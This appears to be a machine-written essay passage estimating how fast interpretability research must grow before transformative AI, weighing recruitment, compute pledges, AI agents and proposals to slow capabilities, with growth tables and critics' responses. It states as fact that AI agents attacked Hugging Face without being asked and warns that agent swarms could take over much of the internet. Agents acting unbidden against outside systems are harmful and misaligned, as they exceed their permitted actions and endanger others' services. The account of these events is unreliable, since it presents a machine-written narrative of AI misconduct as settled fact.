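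Research on COVID-19 grew much faster, because scientists switched to it from other subjects. John Ioannidis and colleagues, in *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* (2021), counted 720,801 people who had published papers related to the disease by August 2021, about a year and a half after it appeared. They came from all 174 scientific subfields in the study. Most were not full-time COVID researchers, and some of the papers were poor, but the episode shows that a field can grow many times over within a year without waiting for new graduates.

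Researchers could switch to interpretability in the same way. But virologists already knew how to study a virus, whereas nobody yet has a proven method for finding deception in a frontier model. Newcomers might therefore crowd into whatever topics are easiest to publish on.

### Where extra capacity could come from

Neuroscientists and physicists are the obvious recruits. Amodei urged neuroscientists in particular to consider the field, because artificial neurons are much easier to record than biological ones and some findings may also apply to brains. To grow 2.1-fold in the coming year, the field of 310 would need to add about 340 people, equal to around 1% of the Society for Neuroscience's membership. The MATS programme had about five fellows per mentor in the summer of 2022. At that ratio, 340 newcomers would need nearly 70 mentors, which would be difficult but possible for the field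 to provide.

Public money could pay for the university posts. A thousand researchers at $200,000 each would cost $200 million a year, nearly as much as interpretability now receives from all sources. But a government that announced a programme in January 2027 would probably not have many people in post by the end of that year. Public funding is a good investment if transformative AI arrives after 2030, but nearly useless for a 2027 deadline unless it goes to existing groups.

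Companies could act sooner by reserving a fixed share of their computing power for interpretability, since they already have the chips. OpenAI's 20% promise showed that such a pledge is unreliable when outsiders can't check it. Embedded evaluators could now check whether a company keeps its pledge, if companies let them see how computing power is allocated. The reserved computing power would be most useful for testing tools on the newest models and for running AI agents, because only about 50 people at Anthropic could use it directly.

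Opening closed models to more outsiders would not require new staff or much computing power. If 35 to 130 of the world's 310 interpretability researchers are on company teams, roughly 60% to 90% of the field works elsewhere, mostly on models well behind the frontier. If a company like Anthropic let even 50 of these people run experiments inside its current models, the number of researchers studying those models directly could double. The company would need engineers to build a secure service, but that should take months rather than years.

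AI labour is the only input that could grow thirteenfold in a year. A company could assign hundreds of agents to interpretability immediately. If AI sped up interpretability 1.7-fold, as it has apparently sped up capabilities work at Anthropic, work that would take 3.3 years on the current trend would take about two, with the trend in hiring unchanged. This is the most plausible way for interpretability to be ready by the end of 2028, but it depends on researchers finding a way to check the agents' work.

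The realistic options for closing the gap by 2027 are greater access to frontier models, more computing power and AI agents, but even together they would probably fall short. Recruiting and public funding become more valuable the later transformative AI arrives.

### Slowing capabilities down

The other way to close the gap is to delay the deadline. In 2025, Amodei proposed using part of a one- or two-year lead over China to work on interpretability. In support, he pointed to the field's recent pace, writing that a year earlier nobody could trace a model's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it. He also warned that if the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, any slowdown would be "essentially impossible".

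By September 2026, Amodei wanted companies to slow down soon because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He wants companies to spend that time on interpretability, alignment, testing and better operations (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

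He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a year of delay would help interpretability more now than it would have then, because researchers can look for the causes of misbehaviour that has actually happened.

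On 30 November, Amodei (2026) made the plan more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and powers for the government to pace the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own.

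Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next large training run is estimated to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. All of these estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

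The growth model shows how much each delay would help if the original deadline were the end of 2027. It assumes 3.3 trend years of work and progress proportional to researcher-years.

| Delay | What might produce it | Staff growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13-fold |
| 2 weeks | 14-day wait after each new model | 11-fold |
| 2 months | 60- to 90-day wait | 7-fold |
| 1 year | Lower end of Amodei's "year or two" | 2.1-fold |
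| 2 years | Upper end of Amodei's "year or two" | 1.3-fold |

With a two-year delay, interpretability would need to grow only a little faster than 21% a year. But the delay would push the deadline back only to the end of 2029, a few months before the earliest date in Amodei's bet. If interpretability needs until 2035, a delay of a year or two would be far too short.

A waiting period would also give safety researchers access to the best AI labour before capabilities researchers, by 14 days, or 90 under the proposed law. Anthropic's pledge covers only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models, so its interpretability team could use a new model during the wait. Companies might stretch the definition of safety research to get around the restriction, so an evaluator would need to check how they used the model.

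### Who rejects a slowdown, and who wants a longer one

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that US President Donald Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, also disagreed with it. China's Global Times newspaper called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, and some critics saw it as marketing for Anthropic's share sale.

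Competition with China is the most serious of these objections, because Amodei's 2025 plan depended on the United States being far enough ahead to give up some of its lead. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, lag by four to seven months. That lag may understate the American lead, but it gives little support for a lead of one or two years. Amodei's answer is to keep restricting chip exports and make American models harder to steal or copy, while seeking an agreement with China.

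Others think he asks for too little. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than any American lead, so the United States should pause AI research now and negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, Lifland would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. On his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude remain before the most dangerous stage, the waits would total 12 weeks.

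Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He also admits that Anthropic's position near the front speeds up the whole industry. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's example leads rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed by the time Amodei asked the industry to slow down.

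Naam's data give another reason to doubt that companies need to slow down. If AI is much worse at real research than benchmarks suggest, interpretability researchers may already have the extra years that Amodei wants to create. But if a company waited unnecessarily, it would lose some revenue and perhaps its lead, whereas going ahead too soon would leave it with a powerful model that nobody could reliably check.
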